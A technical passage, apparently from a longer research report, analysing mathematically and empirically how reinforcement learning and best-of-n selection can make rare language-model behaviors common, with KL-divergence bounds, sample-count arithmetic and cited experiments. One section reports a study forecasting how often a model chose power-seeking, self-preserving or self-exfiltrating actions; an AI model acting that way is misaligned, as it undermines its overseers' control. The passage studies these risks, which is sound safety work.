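The spread of the rewards now matters as well as their mean, and it matters more as β falls. If a behavior has the same mean reward as its alternatives but a standard deviation of 1.5 rather than their 1, the tilt adds 0.6 nats to its log-odds at β = 1 and 62.5 nats at β = 0.1.

When rewards are heavy-tailed, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Z, the average of exp(r/β), is therefore infinite for every β, and the tilted distribution does not exist. The objective has no best solution, because a model can achieve arbitrarily high expected reward with almost no penalty.

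For instance, suppose that the share of reference responses with a reward above t is 1/t². Only one response in 100 million then has a reward above 10,000. A model that raises the combined probability of those responses to 0.1%, and otherwise matches the reference model, increases expected reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.01 nats. Raising the combined probability of responses with rewards above one million to just 0.01% increases expected reward by more, at least 100, with a smaller KL divergence of about 0.002 nats.

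Such a model has an enormous average reward and behaves normally at least 99.9% of the time. Heavy tails therefore remove the ceiling on reward without necessarily making any behavior common. Real reward models do have a maximum, because response length and computer precision are limited, but it can be too high for the bound to be useful. Developers can restore a meaningful G by clipping rewards at a value they choose.

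### A limit from the measured KL divergence

A different limit uses only D, the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, so it can be applied without knowing the rewards or β. It holds for a model trained with any algorithm.

This makes the limit useful for runs without a penalty, since developers can still measure the divergence. Lambert shows the log of one such run, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with β = 0. The reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. The limit is also useful when β varies, as Lambert recounts it did in the first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models. Its researchers set a target for the KL divergence, and a controller changed β by up to 2% at each step to stay near it.

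Write p for the behavior's probability under the reference model and a for its probability after training. The limit follows in three steps.

1. Sort all responses into two groups, the behavior and everything else. Merging outcomes in this way can only lower a KL divergence, so a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.
2. Split the logarithms. This gives a ln(1/p) + (1 − a) ln(1/(1 − p)) − H(a) ≤ D, where H(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a).
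3. The second term is never negative, and H(a) is never more than ln 2. Dropping the one and replacing the other gives

**a ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p)**

With p = 10⁻⁹ and D = 10, the right-hand side is 10.69/20.72, so the behavior can reach at most about 52%.

| Starting probability | D = 1 | D = 5 | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 25% | 82% | no limit | no limit |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12% | 41% | 77% | no limit |
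| 10⁻⁹ | 8% | 27% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 2% | 8% | 15% | 30% |

The KL divergence from the base model needed to make a behavior nearly certain grows with the logarithm of the behavior's rarity. A one-in-a-million behavior requires about 14 nats, and a behavior a thousand times rarer requires only 7 more.

A real model will usually stay well below these ceilings, because it could reach them only if all of its divergence from the base model came from raising one behavior. Wu and colleagues prove that a tilt on correctness alone reaches a given rate of correct answers with the least KL divergence. Ordinary preference training also changes tone, length and format, and these changes count toward D.

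A bound based on KL divergence alone can greatly overstate how likely a rare behavior can become. If a developer draws 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, the KL divergence is at most ln 1,000 − 0.999, or 5.9 nats. A divergence of that size could raise a behavior's probability from one in a billion to as much as 32%. But this selection multiplies the probability of any response by at most 1,000, so the behavior's probability cannot exceed one in a million.

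D must be the divergence over whole responses, so an average of 0.02 nats per token in a training log means about 10 nats for a 500-token response. D is usually also averaged over prompts. The limit is linear in D, so it still holds for the behavior's average rate, provided that p is no higher than the stated value on any prompt. On a single prompt, the divergence may be much larger than the average.

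### Theorem 2.5 of *The Invisible Leash?*

The first version of the paper by Wu and colleagues, from July 2025, contains another limit based on KL divergence. It concerns a single update. Before the update, the model is within a KL divergence of δ from the base model, and the response in question has a base probability of at most τ. The update tilts the current model by a reward between 0 and 1, then gives a share γ of the probability to a separate exploration distribution. In the notation used here, Theorem 2.5 states that the response's new probability is at most

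(1 − γ) · exp(1/β) · (τ + √(2δ)) + γ

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. If the KL divergence between two distributions is δ, their total absolute difference is at most √(2δ), which equals 1 at δ = 0.5 nats. Since exp(1/β) is greater than 1, the whole expression is then at least 1, so it places no limit on a probability beyond the 1 it can never exceed.

For ordinary values of β, the theorem stops being informative at a much smaller δ, because exp(1/β) multiplies the square root. At β = 1, it becomes uninformative once δ reaches 0.07 nats. At β = 0.1, the threshold is about a billionth of a nat, which any real training run exceeds almost immediately.

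Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound for rare responses because it limits the difference between two probabilities regardless of how small they are. The log-ratio argument gives a tighter one. If p is 10⁻⁹ and the model has moved by 0.5 nats, the response's probability before the update is at most 5.8%. A further tilt at β = 1 adds at most 1 nat to its log-odds, so its probability after the update is at most 14%.

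## How many samples does training need to find a rare behavior?

A behavior with probability p needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The tilt formula leaves out this requirement because it describes the best solution to the training objective, not how training reaches it. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO learn from responses that the model generates, so a behavior that never appears in those responses earns no reward, even if the best solution would make it much more likely.

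### The chance of one appearance

The chance that N independent samples all miss the behavior, (1 − p)ᴺ, is close to exp(−pN) when p is small. Setting it to 5% and solving for N gives

N ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

An even chance of one appearance takes about 0.7/p samples, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p.

| Starting probability | Expected appearances in a million samples | Chance of at least one | Samples for a 95% chance |
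|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | nearly 100% | 30,000 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 95% | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 63% | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 10% | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.1% | 3 billion |

The OLMo 2 run that Lambert shows lasted about a million episodes, each with one response, so a million samples is a realistic number. With that many samples, developers cannot count on seeing a behavior rarer than about three in a million, and they will probably never see one rarer than one in ten million. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that if only the complete target is rewarded, a model that never samples the target learns nothing about it.

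A run also spreads its samples over many prompts, and a behavior may be possible on only a few of them. If religious advice is relevant to 1% of the prompts, a million samples include only 10,000 opportunities to give it, so the cutoff on those prompts is three in 10,000. But a single favorable prompt can supply most of the examples. A behavior with a probability of 1% on one prompt should appear about ten times in 1,000 responses to that prompt, even if it is almost impossible on every other prompt.

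The same arithmetic applies to preference data that developers sample from the model. A set of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses, so it may well contain no example of a behavior rarer than about 1.5 in 100,000.

A training run can end far from the ideal solution. The tilt at β = 0.08 gave 99% probability to a one-in-a-billion behavior whose reward was 2 higher than that of its alternatives, but a run of a million samples has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing that behavior. Lowering β doesn't help, because β doesn't affect what the model generates before its first update.

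The mismatch grows with rarity because the tilt needed to make a behavior common increases only with the logarithm of its rarity, while the number of samples needed to see it increases in direct proportion. A one-in-a-billion behavior needs a β only a third lower than a one-in-a-million behavior does to become equally common, but seeing it takes a thousand times as many samples.

### Best-of-n selection

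Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-reward response out of n drawn from the reference model, shows the cost of sampling directly. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the winner when no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that one draw scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Response y wins if all n draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so its new probability is

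F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is ref(y), the response's original probability. Factoring the expression gives ref(y) times a sum of n terms, each at most one, so selection multiplies a response's probability by at most n. The same limit holds for behaviors, even with ties, because a behavior with probability p can be selected only if it appears among the n draws. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np.

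Only responses that score close to the top gain the full factor of n. When each response has a very small probability, the factor is about n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(y) is the probability that y outscores a single draw. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* gives a formula of this form. With n = 100, a response that outscores 90% of draws becomes about 340 times rarer, because at least one of the other 99 draws almost always scores higher.

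As long as a behavior stays rare, a tilt that adds k nats multiplies its probability by about eᵏ. To match that increase, best-of-n selection needs at least eᵏ draws, which is about 55 for 4 nats, 22,000 for 10 nats, and 485 million for 20 nats. Twenty nats is the most that β = 0.05 allows with rewards of 0 and 1. Beirami and colleagues find very good trade-offs between quality and KL divergence with fewer than 1,000 draws, but 1,000 draws can match a tilt of at most 6.9 nats. A model that perfectly imitates the selected samples has the same limit.

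Beirami and colleagues also show that ln n − (n − 1)/n, a common formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n selection, is only an upper limit, though earlier papers treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. A developer who relies on the formula may therefore overestimate how far selection has moved the model.

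### Why one sighting is not enough

Even when a rare behavior does appear and earns a reward, a single update usually changes its probability very little. Suppose a model has only two possible responses, the rare behavior with reward 1 and an alternative with reward 0. In a softmax over two responses, the behavior's log-odds, θ, determine both probabilities. The expected reward is p itself, so an algorithm that follows the exact gradient of expected reward (the policy gradient) changes θ at the rate

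dθ/dt = p(1 − p)

where t is the learning rate times the number of updates. *LearnAlign* (2025), on choosing training data for reinforcement learning, derives the same factor for one correct and one incorrect response. When the behavior has a probability of one in a million, the gradient is about a million times smaller than the reward gap.

A change in θ also has little effect on p when p is small, which brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time. The probability therefore grows at the rate p²(1 − p)². Integrating from the starting probability p₀ to 50% gives the take-off time:

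T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

The first term dominates when p₀ is small. T is about 1,013 for a one-in-a-thousand behavior and 1,000,027 for a one-in-a-million behavior. The probability takes half of this time to double and 90% of it to grow tenfold. A developer watching the reward during training would see an almost flat line for most of the run.

In the same model, a single rewarded sample has little effect when training uses samples instead of exact gradients. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline subtracted from the reward, each rewarded sample adds at most 0.1 to θ, and the other samples change nothing. The first rewarded sample of a one-in-a-million behavior raises its odds by about 10%, so the next one takes nearly as long to appear. Raising the behavior's probability to 50% takes roughly 10 million samples, of which about 150 are rewarded.

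Lin and Ie (2026) prove in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* that the take-off time grows at least in proportion to 1/p for any differentiable model whose log-probability gradient stays below some fixed size. They assume exact gradients and show that training on many examples or in small batches cannot beat this rate by more than a constant factor. With many examples, p is the starting probability of the easiest one.

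Maximum-likelihood training requires someone to supply examples of the behavior, but it is much faster because its take-off time grows only with ln(1/p). In the two-response model, it takes about 15 units of time instead of a million. Lin and Ie use this difference to explain why developers usually fine-tune on worked examples before they start reinforcement learning.

Other algorithms can't improve much on the 1/p rate if they learn only whether a finished response was right. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study a linear model on fixed features, where each prompt has one correct response and a minimum margin separates the correct tokens from the others. Their method needs a number of reward checks that grows as 1/p, which is close to the fewest possible in the worst case. If the base model does no better than random guessing, p shrinks exponentially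 with response length. With ten candidate tokens at each of 20 positions, p is 10⁻²⁰.

### Counting successful groups

In larger models with real sampling noise, whether a training run learns a rare behavior depends partly on luck. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measures the odds with small language models trained from scratch on text puzzles. A familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works in these puzzles, but after it has failed a few times, switching to another tool is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed this switch, and so how likely the base model was to try it.

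They then trained the models with GRPO. Because it compares rewards only within a group of attempts at the same problem, a group in which every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, teaches nothing. Before training, the researchers calculated how many groups should contain at least one win from switching, and this count predicted which of 400 runs learned to switch:

| Expected successful groups | Share of runs that took off |
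|---|---|
| about 10 | one in ten |
| about 35 | half |
| about 80 | nine in ten |

When the switch appeared in one in 232 or fewer of the games' decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training cut the switch's already small probability by a quarter to a half in these runs, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned it.

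How a run divides its samples also matters. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned the behavior with groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256, since a second success in the same group adds little. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each, which also meant eight times as many groups, raised the number of runs that learned it from one to ten. Splitting a fixed number of attempts across eight restarts from the base model lowered that number from nine to three, because each restart discarded earlier progress.

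If the threshold of 35 held elsewhere, a million samples would give even odds of learning a behavior with a probability of about 35 in a million. That is about 12 times the probability a behavior needs to have a good chance of appearing once. But Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues stress that the threshold is specific to their puzzles and training recipe. A strong KL penalty raised it by about half, and lower learning rates doubled or tripled it.

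### The coverage profile

Researchers use the word coverage for how readily a model produces the responses that later training or selection needs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile that compares a model with a target distribution π:

Cov_N = the probability, for y drawn from π, that π(y)/model(y) ≥ N

It is the share of the target's responses to which the model assigns at most 1/N of the target's probability, averaged over prompts. A smaller value is better.

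Suppose the target always shows some behavior but otherwise keeps the model's own relative probabilities. The ratio is then 1/p for every response in the behavior, where p is the model's probability of showing the behavior. If p is 1% on nine-tenths of the prompts and one in a million on the rest, Cov_N at N = 1,000 is 10%. Best-of-n selection with 1,000 draws succeeds on nearly all the easier prompts and almost none of the others, so it falls about 10% short of the target. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general and up to constant factors, a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n selection to match a target. They note that the role of coverage in reinforcement learning is less well understood.

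The KL divergence gives a much cruder estimate. Chen and colleagues show that Cov_N is at most the target's KL divergence from the model divided by ln(N/e). In the example, the divergence is 5.5 nats, so the limit is 94%, while the true value is 10%. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. A lower pretraining loss therefore does not guarantee that a desired response has become easier to sample.

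Their main results explain why training on text tends to produce good coverage, but two assumptions limit what they imply for rare behaviors. The results assume that some model in the class being trained can match the data distribution exactly, and that responses in the data succeed at the later task reasonably often, say 10% of the time. The second assumption may fail for a rare value expression. If the expression appears once per million responses in the data, a model that never produces it has a Cov_N of only one in a million at every N. By this measure the model covers its data almost perfectly, even though no amount of sampling would produce the behavior.

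### Coverage collapse

Policy-gradient training can fail even if the base model has good coverage. Unlike best-of-n selection, which always samples from the base model, policy-gradient training samples from the model it is updating, and early updates can make the best response rarer.

Training can make the best response less likely when a more common response has nearly as high a reward. Each response's score in the softmax changes in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and current probabilities of 2%, 90% and 8%. The average reward is 0.83. The best response's score rises at a rate of 0.02 × 0.17 = 0.0034, and the second-best response's rises at 0.90 × 0.07 = 0.063, more than 18 times as fast. As a result, the best response loses probability even though the average reward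 goes up.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows how much such a rival can slow training. When the best of three responses started at 5% and a rival at 1%, training with exact gradients came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When these two probabilities were swapped, training took more than 7,000 updates, over 70 times as many, just to move away from the rival.

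Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that the loss can be far more severe, and they call it coverage collapse. Their theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm from which PPO and GRPO derive. For any target shortfall ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. Before the model can settle within ε of the highest possible reward, the best response's probability must fall to about

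exp(−c/√ε)

for some constant c. The number of updates needed grows at least in proportion to the inverse of this probability. Reducing ε to a quarter doubles the exponent. The average reward rises throughout, so the reward curve gives no warning that the best response is disappearing.

The theorem assumes a single prompt, a separate adjustable score for each response, exact gradients and a fixed learning rate of at most 1/5. The collapse is therefore not caused by sampling noise or by interference between responses that share parameters. The theorem shows that the collapse can happen, but not how often it happens with real models. Huang and colleagues expect the effect to persist in practice because their example is so simple.

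A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent the collapse, whatever its strength β. The model can come within ε of the highest reward only if β is roughly ε or smaller. The penalty acts like a bonus of β · ln(ref(y)/q(y)) for a response that has become rarer. At β = 0.01, a response that has become a thousand times rarer gets a bonus of only 0.07, and the update multiplies this bonus by the response's tiny probability. Huang and colleagues show that periodically resetting the reference model avoids the problem.

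Best-of-n selection avoids this difficulty. If the base model gives the best response a probability of one in six, 17 draws will include it at least 95% of the time. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence that the base model could not produce the behavior.

### Estimating a probability when no sample shows the behavior

If N samples contain no example of a behavior, its probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

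The rule assumes that the samples are independent, that they come from the prompts of interest, and that the developer recognizes every example of the behavior. If a classifier misses half of the examples, the upper limit doubles to 6/N. More importantly, the rule gives no lower limit. After 10,000 samples without an example, the behavior's probability could be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴⁰, and making it common would require a tilt about 81 nats larger in the second case.

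A developer can get a lower bound on a behavior's probability by writing a response that shows the behavior and multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the response's tokens. The behavior is at least as likely as that one response, but for a long response the bound is usually too small to be useful. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the exact probability of the rare switch at each point where the model could make it, and sampled only the rest of the game. This combination works best when a few tokens decide whether a response shows the behavior.

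In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use differences between prompts instead. For each prompt in a small test set, they measure the probability p that a response shows the behavior, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how likely the behavior is on the most susceptible prompt in a much larger set.

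For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. At these two thresholds, −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The forecast probability is then about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk in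 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating actions in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. These questions are more like tests of value expression than requests for chemical instructions are, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it writes freely.

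These forecasts assume that the small and large sets of prompts come from the same distribution, and they depend heavily on which ten prompts score highest. Most of the tests on dangerous substances used the probability of one specific output, which researchers can calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. To estimate the probability that the model gives any useful instructions, the researchers had to sample 100 to 500 responses per prompt. If none of those responses shows the behavior on any prompt, they have no scores to fit a line to.

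## What do experiments show when the starting probability is known?

A behavior's starting probability largely predicts whether reinforcement learning will make it common. When researchers set or measured this probability before training, behaviors that started at a few percent usually became common, and most behaviors that never appeared in thousands of samples stayed absent. Between these extremes, the outcome depended on the model, the reward and the training recipe.

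### A fixed quotation

Clay and colleagues trained models to produce, word for word, a 68-character movie quotation that compares life to a box of chocolates. They prepared three versions of each of four Qwen models. The first was the unmodified model. They fine-tuned the second on a mixture of 20% target quotation and 80% other movie lines, which made the quotation more likely. For the third, they reversed the training signal to make the quotation less likely, until it appeared in none of 10,000 samples.

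They then trained every version with a sparse reward. A response scored up to 1 if it contained the complete quotation, with a deduction for extra text, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation before and after this training.

| Model | Probability raised first | Unmodified | Probability suppressed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
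| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The run that started at 3.52% added 10.2 nats to the quotation's log-odds, while the runs that started at 0.48% and 0.31% added only 3.1 and 0.8 nats. An ideal tilt that added 10.2 nats would have raised those two starting probabilities to 99.2% and 98.8%. Unless the penalties in those two runs were much stronger than in the first, the objective allowed a far larger increase than training achieved.

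Part of the shortfall may be due to limited training time. The reward of the unmodified Qwen2-7B stayed nearly flat for about 40 updates before it rose. Under the take-off formula for two responses, a model that starts at 0.48% should take about six times as long to take off as one that starts at 3.52%, and a model that starts at 0.31% about ten times as long. The Qwen3-1.7B run under the sparse reward seems to have stopped early. Clay and colleagues' table shows a twentyfold increase, although they write that the model failed entirely.

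Chance may also explain some of the variation in results. In the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, 138 of 210 runs learned none of the nine rules, 53 learned all nine, and 19 learned some. Two runs with the same settings could end at opposite extremes, so a single run that starts near the threshold is weak evidence either way.

### Dense rewards

A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the response into the target. The reward was 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer text. With it, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, which had never produced the quotation, stayed at zero, and so did the suppressed models.

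A dense reward can make a target easier to find but weaken the final preference for it. A response that leaves out the word "gonna" is six edits from the target and earns 0.91, so the complete quotation earns only 0.09 more. Under the sparse reward, it earns 1 more. At β = 0.1, tilting would therefore raise the log-odds of the complete quotation over this near miss by 0.9 nats with the dense reward and by 10 nats with the sparse one. Consistent with this, Clay and colleagues found that the Qwen3-1.7B version that already produced the quotation 14% of the time matched the exact wording less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

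They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The task is to count the integer pairs (x, y), each between −100 and 100, for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. The pair (0, 0) is in both groups, so the answer is 117, and counting that pair twice gives 118. For the dense reward, a second language model checked five intermediate steps, worth 0.6 in total. The answer 118 also earned 0.6, and 117 earned 1.

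| | Probability raised first | Unmodified | Probability suppressed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 128 samples. The 3.9% is five correct answers, so the true starting probability could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The model gave 13 correct answers after training with the sparse reward, which is barely distinguishable from no improvement, but it gave 118 after the dense reward, which is clearly an improvement.

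The experiments by Clay and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviors with "vanishing support" in the base model. The two large successes started at about 0.5% and 4%, and at 0.5% a batch of 1,000 responses already contains about five complete examples. When the target never appeared before training, it never appeared afterward with either reward. Under the dense reward, the suppressed mathematics model relearned the steps, and its average reward rose to about 0.6, which is what a response earns for completing every step, or for answering 118, without reaching 117. It still gave the correct answer in none of 128 samples.

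*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, using programming puzzles in a language the researchers invented. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. Rewarding the model for the share of test cases it passed improved partial scores, but the rate of complete solutions stayed below 0.01%. When the researchers used that reward only as a warm-up and then rewarded only complete solutions, the success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 updates and then rose to nearly 100%. This is much better evidence that partial credit can help make an initially unseen behavior common, although partial credit alone was not enough.

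Some rewards described as dense provide little useful feedback. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small model to find paths through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Two of their methods credit a step if responses that continue from it succeed more often. Since no response succeeded, no step earned credit. They then had stronger models, which solved 65% or 85% of the graphs, judge the steps. Between 50% and 60% of the steps now received some credit, but the trained model still solved no graphs and often repeated characters. Clay and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their reward on a solution they already had.

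### Random rewards

Clay and colleagues also trained models with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, regardless of the response. Every response then has the same expected reward, so the ideal solution under any KL penalty is the reference model, and any lasting change comes from the training process.

Training a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts lowered its score on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from 86% to about 32% within 400 updates. Its scores on general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only two or three points. When the random rewards covered 10,000 varied prompts, all three scores collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, got better at mathematics when trained on a narrow set of mathematics prompts.

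Clay and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts mostly reinforce a model's common responses, because the model samples those most often. This helps if the common response is correct and hurts if it is wrong. Training can therefore make a rare behavior rarer even when the reward does not depend on it.

### Questions that only one of two models solves

On ordinary benchmarks nobody sets the starting probability, but researchers can estimate it by drawing many samples. Wu and colleagues did this for models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 responses to each mathematics question and mostly 1,024 or 2,048 to each other question, and counted a question as solved if at least one response passed. Most of the starting models had already gone through fine-tuning on reasoning examples. The newest version of the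 paper reports these totals:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
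| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. On mathematics alone, the first ProRL model gained 5 and lost 56. The first version of the paper highlighted two mathematics benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, where the model gained 3 questions and lost 48, and the newest version has the same counts. Yet the same model became much more reliable, with its average single-attempt accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rising from 54.5% to 65.4%.

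The losses must come from training that doesn't reach the ideal solution or from side effects on questions outside the training data, because the ideal tilt can't cause them. With a fixed reference model and rewards of 0 and 1, it never lowers the probability of a correct answer, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, the expected number of solved questions can't fall, however many attempts each model gets. Sampling settings may add to the losses, since top-p sampling discards more alternatives when a model's probabilities are more concentrated.

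Training can improve a model without reducing the number of questions it can solve. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by imitating worked solutions and by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning model scored 40.8% with one attempt, and the imitation model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the imitation model scored 66.9% and the reinforcement learning model 55.2%. The imitation model solved at least as many questions as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while the reinforcement learning model solved fewer on four of them.

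Chance can produce some of these gains and losses. If both models have a 1 in 8,192 chance of solving a question with each response, then with 8,192 responses each, there is a 23% chance that only the trained model solves it and the same chance that only the starting model does. A single gained question is therefore poor evidence of a new ability. Results also differ between versions of the paper. On AIME 2024, with the same number of attempts, the starting model solves 26 of 30 questions and the trained model 23 in the first version, compared with 28 and 25 in the newest. New samples or revised answer checking could explain the difference. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain 163 losses against 36 gains.

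Some gains are too large to be due to chance. In one set of puzzles, the model must find a valid coloring of a graph with 20 nodes. The starting model almost never succeeded in one attempt, but it solved 41% of the puzzles within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096. Its success rate on a typical puzzle was therefore around one in 2,000. After training, it succeeded 88% of the time in a single attempt. This is an increase of about 9.6 nats in log-odds, which tilting with a small β can easily produce.

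Training can just as clearly reduce how many problems a model solves when it gets many attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the starting model solved 40% and the trained model solved 30%.

### Combining two skills

A model may have every skill a problem needs and still not produce a complete solution. Qu (2026) tested this in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G.

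Qu first gave three small models different training. Some learned only F, and others learned F and G separately. Qu then trained some of each group on 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. All of them then went through the same reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded only a fully correct sequence. The table shows single-attempt success on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

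| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

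The three models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but two of them never learned to combine the operations without mixed examples. A hundred mixed examples were enough for those two to learn the combination.

Gemma is the exception, because it appears to go from zero to 47.6%. Qu found that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. That is at least six successes in 128,000 attempts, or about one in 21,000. At that rate, the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would contain 0.45 successes on average, so a score of zero on the test was to be expected.

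A low average rate can also hide a few prompts on which the model succeeds much more often. The Qwen3-1.7B model that started at 0.3% had solved only 5 of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts. On those five it must have succeeded about 9% of the time, often enough for a group of attempts to include a success. This may be why a starting rate of 0.1% rose to 23% here, while one of 0.31% rose only to 0.71% in the quotation experiment.

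The models trained on F and 300 mixed examples failed almost all tests of G alone but used G correctly inside some sequences. A model that lacks a skill in one test format can therefore still have it in another. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a related effect of pretraining. Models later discovered new multi-step strategies only if they had seen the basic steps in sustained procedures during pretraining. Seeing about the same number of steps without that structure did not help.

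### What finite sampling cannot distinguish

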